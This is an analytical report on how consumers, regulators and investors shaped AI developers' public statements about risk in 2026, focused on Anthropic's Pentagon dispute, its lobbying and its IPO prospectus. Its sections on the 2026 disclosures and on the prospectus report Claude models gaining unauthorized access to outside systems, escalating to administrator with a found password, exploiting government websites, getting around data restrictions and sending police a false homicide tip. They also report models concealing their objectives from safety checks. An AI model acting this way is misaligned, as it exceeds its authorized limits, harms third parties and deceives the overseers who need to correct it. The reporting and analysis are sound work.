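Claude's share kept growing after news coverage faded, reaching 16.6% in July before slipping to 14.4% in August, when its downloads were 57% below the March high, according to Apptopia. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that, in card-payment data on 28 million US consumers, the number paying for Claude also grew, by roughly 75% between January and mid-May.

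Claude also drew people for reasons other than the dispute. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by the same card-data firm, which found that paid subscriptions rose especially sharply between January and February. The article partly credits new tools such as Claude Code. Anthropic had also bought Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, and these lifted Claude's daily users by 11%, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. 9to5Mac noted that Claude entered the top ten of Apple's US chart on February 13, two weeks before Amodei's refusal.

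Most people who started using Claude seem to have kept using ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of Claude's US app users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers. Huang thinks many people who deleted ChatGPT moved to Claude, which could also be true if they were a minority of Claude's new users.

OpenAI's consumer business recovered quickly, if it was ever in trouble. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in May. In the third quarter it overtook TikTok to become the world's highest-earning app for the first time, and Claude ranked eighth, according to Sensor Tower figures cited in the Taiwanese news report *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026).

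### What the customers were reacting to

Few of these people were probably rewarding an accurate statement about advanced AI. Anyone could learn from a headline that Anthropic had turned down a contract and OpenAI had taken one. Party politics also played a part. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* found users citing a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political group as a reason to leave ChatGPT. Such a political reaction could easily go the other way for a different company or administration. In an Ipsos survey that EMARKETER cites, 56% of US consumers said they would prefer brands to stay neutral on political issues.

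Digiday points out that in the same week, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause training more powerful models if it could not guarantee they were safe. That change had more to do with advanced AI than the contract did. Yet people kept moving to Claude in large numbers, and if many of them knew about the pledge, it had no visible effect on downloads.

During the Pentagon dispute, Amodei made one claim about what AI can do, writing that it was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs the robotics and automation center at George Mason University, agrees. She had published a paper arguing that government agencies should not let generative AI control any weapon because it makes too many mistakes. But she gave Amodei no credit for saying so. "He caused this mess," she said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation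 but raises questions about AI readiness*, arguing that Anthropic had hyped the technology more than any other company. She put half the blame on the Pentagon for firing the people who could have advised it better. If she is right, the Pentagon is a customer that responded to developers' exaggerated claims.

Some users also accused Altman of opportunism because he had backed Anthropic's position and then signed a deal that Anthropic had rejected. This kind of pressure appears to have made OpenAI's public position more accurate. On February 28 the company said it was confident that its contract ruled out mass surveillance, and two days later it rewrote the contract to better support that claim. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* attributes the change to canceled accounts and to public questions from OpenAI's own employees. Altman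 originally wrote his message about the new clauses for staff, so the change can't be credited to customers alone.

The correction was possible because OpenAI had published the clauses. Lawyers and journalists could compare them with the company's description over a weekend, much as the buyer in Grossman's model can open the box to check the seller's claim.

### Does talk of danger put buyers off?

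The episode could not show how customers react when a developer says that its own technology is dangerous. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that they recoil. Citing research by the historian Richard Popp, she writes that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules that kept any hint of danger out of their advertisements, including mountains, night flying, large bodies of water and maintenance work. Airlines still avoid the word "safety" in marketing and leave it to the legally required briefing before takeoff. Gioino thinks that when Amodei presents Anthropic as the safe company, he keeps reminding people that AI is unsafe.

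Her example of an airline that broke the rule doesn't quite fit, because Pan Am's mistake was to offer too much reassurance. In the 1980s it ran a campaign insisting that it was safe and secure while threats against transatlantic flights were increasing, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. A developer that wanted to avoid this mistake would be more candid about danger.

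Fear also affects airline passengers and AI customers differently. A nervous passenger can avoid a plane crash by staying at home, but someone who fears an AI catastrophe gains almost no protection by canceling a $20 subscription, and may still want help with a spreadsheet. The law also requires every airline to give a safety briefing, so none loses passengers to a rival by giving one.

Gioino can point to polls that show widespread distrust of AI. Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the latest figure that Apptopia cites, 52% were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup found that nearly half of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, and in a Quinnipiac poll more than three-quarters of Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. Amodei has replied that neither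 he nor other chief executives caused this by talking about risk. He blames the industry's failure so far to deliver enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. The polls can't show whether warnings caused the distrust, because they measure feelings about AI in general, which could also come from data centers, bad experiences with a chatbot or worries about jobs.

In *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (April 2026), Axios complains instead that developers know consumers dislike them but don't change what they say. Its main example is Amodei's renewed warning of a "serious employment crisis", which Altman called "fear-based marketing". Paul Argenti, who studies corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, told Axios that the first company to grasp the power of corporate communication would win, and that Google and Microsoft were ahead of the newer developers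 at this.

Developers might not bother to win over people who dislike AI, because those people go on using it. Axios describes a 20-year-old student who felt she had to learn AI, against her own ethics, to compete for jobs. Apptopia looked for a backlash in its September data and found only a mild slowdown. August downloads of the eight leading US chatbot apps were 28.3% below their March high, but time spent per user, excluding xAI's chatbot Grok, rose 6.8% in a month. Dislike of AI may hurt developers more outside the consumer market. Axios cites a count of 48 data center projects, worth over $150 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025.

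Anthropic's growth is evidence against the idea that warnings ruin a developer's business. Its chief executive talks about danger more than almost any of his rivals, and Claude's share of US daily users rose from 1.3% to 16.6% in seven months. The warnings may still have lowered people's opinion of the whole industry while raising Anthropic's standing within it, though no one has measured either effect. If so, candor would help the company that speaks and hurt all the others, which is the reverse of the penalty for going first.

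### What users say they will pay for

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing similar buyers different statements about the risks of advanced AI and recording what they bought. Published experiments have come close to this only for privacy. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), Zou, who works for a company called Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adult AI users from an online panel in June 2026. Zou weighted the answers to match the age and education of AI users nationally. Each person saw six pairs of imaginary subscription plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans varied in price and in whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

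Zou then calculated the price difference that would cancel out each feature. Keeping human reviewers out was worth $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of keeping human reviewers out rose to $15.24. Because people were choosing between hypothetical plans, these figures are a better guide to what they care about most than to what they would actually pay. No plan included a statement about catastrophic risk or came from a company with a record of honesty or dishonesty.

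In an experiment reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that none of their data would leak. Those who used the AI personalization on offer bid more than theory predicted. According to the paper, few real labels could offer that guarantee.

General trust in AI is associated with willingness to pay for it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents to handle various parts of their lives. Those with greater trust in AI had higher odds of being willing to pay something each month (odds ratio 1.52), but trust was not significantly associated with how much they would pay. This is only a correlation, and people may trust AI because they already find it worth paying for.

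Zou's survey has the same problem with cause and effect, but it bears directly on reputation. Claude ranked among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users and 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. ChatGPT's figure among people who had heard of it but didn't use it was higher, at 54%, although the survey took place three months after the boycott. Anthropic's refusal had not made Claude more trusted than ChatGPT among people who knew each only by reputation.

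The survey also shows how little users check what developers say. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% did not know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations, even though developers state this in their policies and it affects users personally. People who haven't looked this up are unlikely to compare forecasts of superintelligence with the evidence.

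### Business buyers

Businesses have more reason to check what AI developers say, and they provide much of the developers' revenue. About 45% of Anthropic's revenue comes through its API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own software, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). There is very little evidence on how these buyers react to developers' statements.

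The best available figures come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and Digiday published them within about a week of the refusal. Of the organizations that paid for generative AI in March 2026, 56% used Anthropic, up from 29% a year earlier, and 84% used OpenAI, slightly fewer than before, so at least 40% used both. Very little of Anthropic's growth can be due to the refusal, which came in the last week of that 12-month period, although Digiday's headline credits it with "enterprise deals". The product is a more likely cause. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but for only 7% of users overall.

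Amodei has told Fortune that putting safety first reassures corporate buyers that Anthropic's models are less risky than its competitors'. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. The risks that worry these buyers are probably leaked data, embarrassing answers and software failures. A reputation for safety could win contracts by easing those worries, even if no buyer has considered whether the company's statements about advanced AI are accurate.

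People who use an AI product through work often can't cancel the subscription if they object to the developer's conduct. Zou found that only 28% of people with a paid plan for Microsoft's Copilot had bought it themselves, and the rest got it through an employer or school. Employers may also care more about the government's opinion of a developer than about their staff's. When Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, companies that sell to the military had a reason to avoid Claude, even if they admired Amodei's stand.

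## How do governments and regulators shape what developers say?

Even a government that buys nothing from a developer can hurt it by writing rules that cut into its profits. A company can delay such rules by persuading officials that nobody knows whether its product is dangerous. In a second paper from 2018, Baum considered whether AI companies would do this. His institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, summarizes the paper in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*.

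### The tobacco method

When researchers linked smoking to cancer in the 1950s, the tobacco industry argued that the science was unsettled. It only had to sustain an impression of disagreement, not prove that cigarettes were safe, because officials hesitate to restrict a profitable product while experts seem to disagree. The industry aimed this message at officials and the public rather than at scientists. Other companies, and people who opposed regulation on principle, later used the same method in debates over acid rain and global warming.

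Baum thought the method could work even better for superintelligence. Outside scientists studied whether smoking causes cancer, but the people who know most about advanced AI are often the ones building it. Companies would not have to invent doubts either, since many computer scientists already had sincere ones, some of them left over from earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment. The uncertainty is also very hard to remove, because nobody can safely build a superintelligence to find out whether it would be catastrophic, so a company could keep calling the question open indefinitely.

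In 2018 Baum found only hints that this was happening. He cited a survey of 45 projects to build AGI, in which only two teams dismissed the risks. He recognized that this was weak reassurance, because ExxonMobil's scientists had confirmed climate science while the company's publicity campaigns cast doubt on it.

He also foresaw that AI companies might do the opposite and express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, which he compared to greenwashing. The two strategies would sound different in an interview, but a company using either one would resist a binding rule when a government proposed it. So it helps to know which rules developers have supported.

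### Public positions and actual bills

Investors and officials have used doubt about AI risk as a political argument more openly than the leading developers have. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen tweeted in March 2024 that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips." Amodei replied in November that the human brain is just math too, according to Fortune (2024). By September 2026 several chief executives were asking for regulation, and *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described their warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington."

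Anthropic's record on particular rules is mixed. In 2025 the Senate considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei called this "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper essay, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He accepted that a patchwork of state laws could cause problems, but objected that the ban would stop states from acting while offering no national plan. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1, according to a letter from Rep. Matsui's office (2025) opposing its revival. Anthropic also backed SB 53, a California measure that requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, 404 Media reported.

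Anthropic supported SB 53 and opposed the ban on state AI laws, and a company that voiced concern only to escape regulation would be unlikely to do both. But SB 53 required little of Anthropic, which had published the kind of safety policy the law calls for before any of its rivals, as Amodei noted in Fortune (2025). Opposing the ban was riskier, because the ban was part of Trump's main domestic bill.

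In May 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, drafted a plan for mandatory testing of frontier models. The government would have evaluated a model for 60 days, a limited group of users would have tried it for another 75, and officials could have blocked a release they judged too risky. Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly objected, and the administration made the plan voluntary and narrower. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk then reportedly raised their own concerns with Trump, and the testing window shrank from 90 days to 30 before he signed the order in June. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal described these events in an October letter demanding records of the companies' contacts with officials, according to 李, in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*.

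The senators were relying on press reports, and the conduct they describe could have an innocent explanation. An executive could want mandatory testing and still think 135 days was too long. But if the reports are right, companies whose leaders warn about AI in public helped make a binding rule optional, much as Baum's second prediction would suggest.

In October 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, something it had broadly opposed. The bill also defined an AI catastrophe as an incident causing 50 or more deaths. Both provisions drew complaints, and Anthropic's head of public affairs walked back parts of the bill (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). The reversal on state laws may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had complained in 2025 that a proposed ban on state rules offered nothing to replace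 them, whereas this bill did. State laws in California and elsewhere also define catastrophe partly by the number of deaths.

A month later Amodei asked Congress for much stricter rules, including a government power to block risky training. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found a "chilly reception" for his ideas outside Anthropic. Congress has also stalled on technology policy before, including on privacy and social media, as Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) notes. A company gives up little by endorsing a law that is unlikely to pass, so its response to a draft that the White House might adopt within weeks is better evidence of what it will accept. However, Amodei may have changed his mind between May and November, since his company had discovered in the meantime that its models had broken into outsiders' computers.

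OpenAI faces a similar suspicion. After its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, published policy proposals, the New York state legislator Alex Bores called them vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. OpenAI told Curi that it had engaged with the administration, both parties and statehouses across the country. That does little to answer Bores's criticism, because a company can do all of that while lobbying against state laws.

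Rumors that developers are more hostile to regulation in private than in public are also hard to assess. One online critic of Anthropic wrote that a few people in Washington and Europe had told him this about the company, but none would go on the record.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics suspect developers of talking up danger to obtain regulation that favors them, a practice known as regulatory capture. For instance, big companies might seek rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for people who want AI to advance faster. Sacks went on to say that Anthropic's real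 agenda was to "backdoor Woke AI" and other rules through Democratic states such as California.

Amodei answered within days. Without naming Sacks, he complained of "inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policy stances," according to Fortune (2025), and said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance about maximizing helpful uses of AI, such as medical breakthroughs, while minimizing harmful ones. 404 Media thought he was trying to calm investors who were watching the president's adviser attack the company. Amodei had defended the company more fully that summer, during a dispute with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said he wanted a "race to the top," in which companies compete to build safer systems, and that Anthropic shared its safety research openly as a public good.

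SB 53 doesn't fit Sacks's charge of regulatory capture well, because its revenue threshold spares the start-ups that such capture is supposed to harm. A developer with no published safety policy would have had more work to comply than Anthropic, but writing one is a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue. His case is stronger against rules that would require lengthy testing of every developer, and Axios reported that he also called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture.

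Critics on the left have a different theory. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were burning through so much money. Either theory could be right about the companies' motives without making their warnings false. But a developer that expects officials to treat every warning as a sales tactic has less reason to issue one, even when its evidence is good.

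### Requests to talk less

Warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity alarmed some politicians in September 2026 and infuriated others. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat as saying that "we should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Trump attacked Amodei and other executives who wanted regulation, and the headline of *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) included his phrase "a sick conspiracy."

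Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, put his objection in a letter to Amodei on October 5. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, quotes much of it. Moreno could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings in it while warning that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction." He cited three statements. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. And Amodei, who had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Moreno concluded that Amodei's instinct was "to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse." (SI stands for super intelligence, the name that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use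 for AI.)

In the passages that Stan quotes, Moreno objects to the effect of saying 25% and to the clash with a share offering, but he doesn't argue that the figure is too high. The two messages are compatible, because a company could have a 25% chance of contributing to a disaster and still make its shareholders rich in the other 75% of cases. His better point is that the "panic-inducing commentary" leaves out how the technology could defend people against the threats it creates. An accurate account of the danger would include any good defenses that exist.

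Curi found that impatience with AI executives had spread through both parties by late October, and she advised the executives to "do less." Lawmakers told her that the executives swung between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in one appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell AI to the public. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained that chief executives such as Altman were telling the world to accept some bad things in return for the benefits. That position may be callous, but it is also candid, and Khanna cited it as a reason not to trust billionaires with safety.

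Baum had expected companies to play down the danger to influence officials, but in this case some officials were pressing a company to do so. Moreno's request was much milder than the tobacco industry's conduct, since he wanted more talk of benefits and national security, not false claims of safety. Still, a developer that complied would leave the public with a more optimistic view than its own staff held.

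The Trump administration's approach to AI makes such requests harder to refuse. According to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), the White House opposes regulation but steers the industry through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A company can criticize officials and still comply with a written standard, but when officials decide case by case, their opinion of the company may affect the result, which gives it a reason to praise them. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had each gotten the government's go-ahead before widely releasing their most powerful models. The companies and the government publicly congratulated each other on their collaboration, while Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes a scramble behind the scenes.

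Executives can be blunter when they think officials aren't listening. In an internal memo that leaked during the Pentagon dispute, Amodei called OpenAI's approach to its deal "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies." Fortune (2026) reported that he apologized after the leak.

Other members of Congress want developers to say more and to keep their promises. A letter from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted Meta's 2025 statement that it would stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that it could not reduce, and a similar promise by OpenAI. Sanders argued that AI had reached that point and told the companies to "stand by your words." His claim is debatable, but the published promises gave him specific commitments to hold the companies to. A company's lawyers might respond to such pressure by making its next promise vaguer.

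### The October 2026 disclosures

Anthropic got into trouble over both the content and the timing of its disclosures. On July 30, 2026, it revealed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests. The earliest occurred in April, and the company had begun reviewing its records only a week before it disclosed the incidents. It cautioned that its account might change.

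The office of Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked Anthropic for the logs on August 10 (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Anthropic replied two weeks later, and Casar's office called the reply insufficient in a second letter, dated September 2. Anthropic had not released the logs or said how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorized limits.

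Anthropic's account of the episode changed. In an interim update on August 31, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company attributed the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment at an outside firm. Its fuller assessment in September also faulted the models, which had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company considered this more serious than the similar behavior it had described in reports on earlier models. Someone who had read only the interim update could easily have blamed the whole episode on the misconfigured test.

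More cases became public on Friday, October 9. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have and got around restrictions on some public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said it did not name them because some of the affected parties had asked it not to, and it judged the behavior less severe than in some earlier incidents. The company called the actions "unintended", while Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026) more harshly describes at least some of them as attempts to break in.

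Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police said that the tip was dated July 18 and that nobody had passed it on for investigation because it looked like spam. They called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

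Federal officials learned of the cases on Thursday, October 8, a day before the public did. They were angry that Amodei had attended a gathering with Trump in late September and had not mentioned any incidents involving government websites. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

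The official's charge assumes that Amodei knew enough in late September to report something. Anthropic's answer doesn't fully rebut this, because a company that is reviewing an incident already knows there is one. The police complaint conflated slow detection with concealment. Slow detection is a sign of weak monitoring, and only the time between noticing an incident and reporting it could count as concealment.

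Posting on a Friday evening added to officials' suspicion. Curi writes that late-week announcements had become routine for Anthropic and OpenAI, and that regulators wondered whether the companies were quietly correcting damaging stories before selling shares or merely had inexperienced staff. Casar's unanswered question about the past year gave officials another reason for suspicion, even if it did not cover these tests.

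Within about ten weeks, Anthropic tried both disclosing early and waiting. In July it published after a week and later had to add a more damaging explanation. In October it finished its reviews first and was accused of hiding the results. Waiting has an honest purpose, since an early report can blame the wrong cause or alarm people over a false lead. But outsiders cannot see whether a company is using the time to check facts or to choose a convenient moment, and a company with something to hide would also say its review was unfinished.

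A developer could reduce the problem by sending the notice before the explanation. Confirming that a model submitted a form to a police website usually takes less time than working out why. Anthropic could have told the agencies the bare facts as soon as it had confirmed them, listed what it did not yet know, and sent its analysis weeks later. Officials would have to accept that some early notices would turn out to be trivial. Some politicians, including Moreno, whose letter arrived three days before the briefing, already think they hear too much alarm from Anthropic.

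The White House responded by ordering AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Anthropic says it is helping a federal task force develop the reporting process, and the industry has asked for clearer instructions. Anthropic also cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior. On October 26, Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026) covered a later report that Claude had accessed voter data without a human prompting it, though officials said there was no foul play.

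Keeping quiet is also risky, because employees talk to journalists. Mills (2026) describes in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* how Axios reported in November on internal safety alarms at frontier AI companies, and leading Democrats demanded new restrictions. When politicians learn of a problem this way, the company has to explain both the problem and its silence.

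## How do investors and stock market listings change the message?

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and most of the profits investors hope for from AI developers are still years away. Share prices therefore depend on what the next models will do, which outsiders can't check, so a developer that needs money has a reason to sound confident about those models. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic wrote that it believed AI would transform the economy more than industrialization, electricity, semiconductors or the internet had, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

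Shareholders in an AI developer have more financial reason to ask about lawsuits than about extinction. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone. Selling the shares to buy government bonds wouldn't protect against that, because the bonds would be worthless too, so the investor can compare the two investments in the other 90% of cases. But if a developer's model helped someone release a virus that killed 10,000 people, lawsuits might bankrupt the developer while the bonds kept most of their value. Talk of extinction can also cost shareholders money if it persuades a government to slow the company down, which gives them a reason to reward silence about it.

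Shareholders' interests also conflict. A shareholder who is about to sell gains at the buyer's expense if the company keeps quiet about a problem. US securities law is meant to protect the buyer, and it is strictest when a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO).

### What a prospectus must contain

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register an offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires the prospectus in that form to include a section on risk factors, the material facts that make the investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. A 1%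 chance of losing a company worth $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $15 billion, so even an executive who thought a catastrophe very unlikely would struggle to call it immaterial.

Section 11 of the act lets buyers sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood, or if it omits a material fact that the rules require or that readers need in order not to be misled. Buyers don't have to prove intent to deceive. The company has very few defenses, but its directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly. Section 11 covers more omissions than Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general antifraud rule. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over half-truths under that rule's ban on misleading statements, but not over pure silence.

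Forecasts in an IPO get less legal protection than those of a company that is already public. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a listed company's failed forecast if the company labeled it as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the company knew it was false. Congress excluded statements made in connection with an IPO, presumably because a new company has no public record against which to judge its forecasts. Meta can therefore predict superintelligence on an earnings call with more legal protection than Anthropic had in its prospectus. A company going public can still rely on the older court doctrine of "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings may keep a forecast from being misleading.

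In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. If a developer wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" without having tested them, investors might have a case even if every executive believed the statement.

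These rules penalize a company for hiding a danger or giving false reassurance, but almost never for warning too much. Having officers and directors sign the filing made reassurance legally riskier for Anthropic, but it also made warnings safer, because each specific warning helps the company's defense if something goes wrong. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, was therefore only partly right when it argued before the filing that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" until the company had to describe it in a signed document.

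The length of a risk section is weak evidence of candor. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the risk sections in technology companies' filings. Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600 when it went public. The second longest, at 50,400 words, was from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, though few people fear that quantum computers will end civilization. The IPO scholar Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common.

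### What a company may say while it sells shares

The Securities Act of 1933 generally forbids a company to offer its shares before it files publicly. The SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. SEC Rule 135 does allow a company to publish a short notice that it plans an offering. Anthropic (2026) used the rule on June 1 to announce that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It said that it had not settled the price or the number of shares and that the offering would depend on market conditions. It gave no reason to buy the shares.

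The rules still allow much other speech. Rule 169 lets a private company keep publishing the kind of factual information it normally gives customers, including product advertisements, but it does not cover forecasts. Rule 163B allows private meetings with large investors to gauge their interest. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, was reportedly taking questions from would-be investors in San Francisco before the prospectus came out, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*.

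These limits did not silence Anthropic's warnings about danger in September, even though the company was between its confidential draft and its public filing. Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Amodei warned that within a year, and perhaps in as little as six months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Neither remark seems intended to sell shares, though an investor who equates danger with power might take it that way.

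### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards, and that increasingly autonomous systems might take harmful actions at scale without human involvement. It also wrote that its models might develop faster than its safety measures. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), the company might not notice the acceleration until afterward.

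Some of Anthropic's more revealing admissions concern its dependence on its own models. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into its successors. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic conceded that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result," as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

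Anthropic acknowledged that its most capable models could give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It described its safeguards as incomplete and wrote that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented." The words "have been" serve a legal purpose. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 in cases where investors complained that the company had described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. Facebook appealed, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2024 without deciding the question. Anthropic therefore had good reason to include its own incidents. According to Mills, it disclosed that four models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. One used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, changed system settings and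 read someone's personal information.

Anthropic also listed threats to its reputation, including several it did not create. It wrote that a serious incident involving any developer's model could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and bring sweeping regulation. It expected that the Pentagon dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain risk designation in September. The company asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan's headline also lists Amodei's reputation among the risk factors.

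*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlights one of these warnings, in which Anthropic told investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." The warning came three weeks after Senator Moreno had complained about the company's alarming statements. It is fairly direct evidence that companies believe speaking about danger can hurt them, although a lawyer would include such a warning even if the chance were small.

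### The same danger in different words

Anthropic describes AI differently depending on the audience. In Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic says it believes AI might be among the most "potentially dangerous technologies in human history" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). In the opening of its prospectus, it instead calls AI one of the "most consequential technologies in human history."

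On economic growth, the company also writes in the prospectus that "we believe" AI will transform every sector, but on extinction it writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers." That sentence omits that the chief executive shares those concerns and has put the chance of disaster as high as 25%. It also makes the danger depend on developers lacking "appropriate safeguards." Hubinger had written seven weeks earlier that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," which suggests that the safeguards for superintelligence do not exist.

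In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who has followed AI safety closely for years, concluded that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

The law partly explains why Anthropic wrote "concerns have been raised" instead of an opinion such as "we believe the risk is 25%." Investors could demand to know what the opinion was based on, whereas nobody could disprove the factual statement that concerns had been raised. Anthropic's staff also disagree about the number, so a single figure would have misrepresented some of them. But the same law applied to the sentence about economic growth, where the company was willing to write "we believe."

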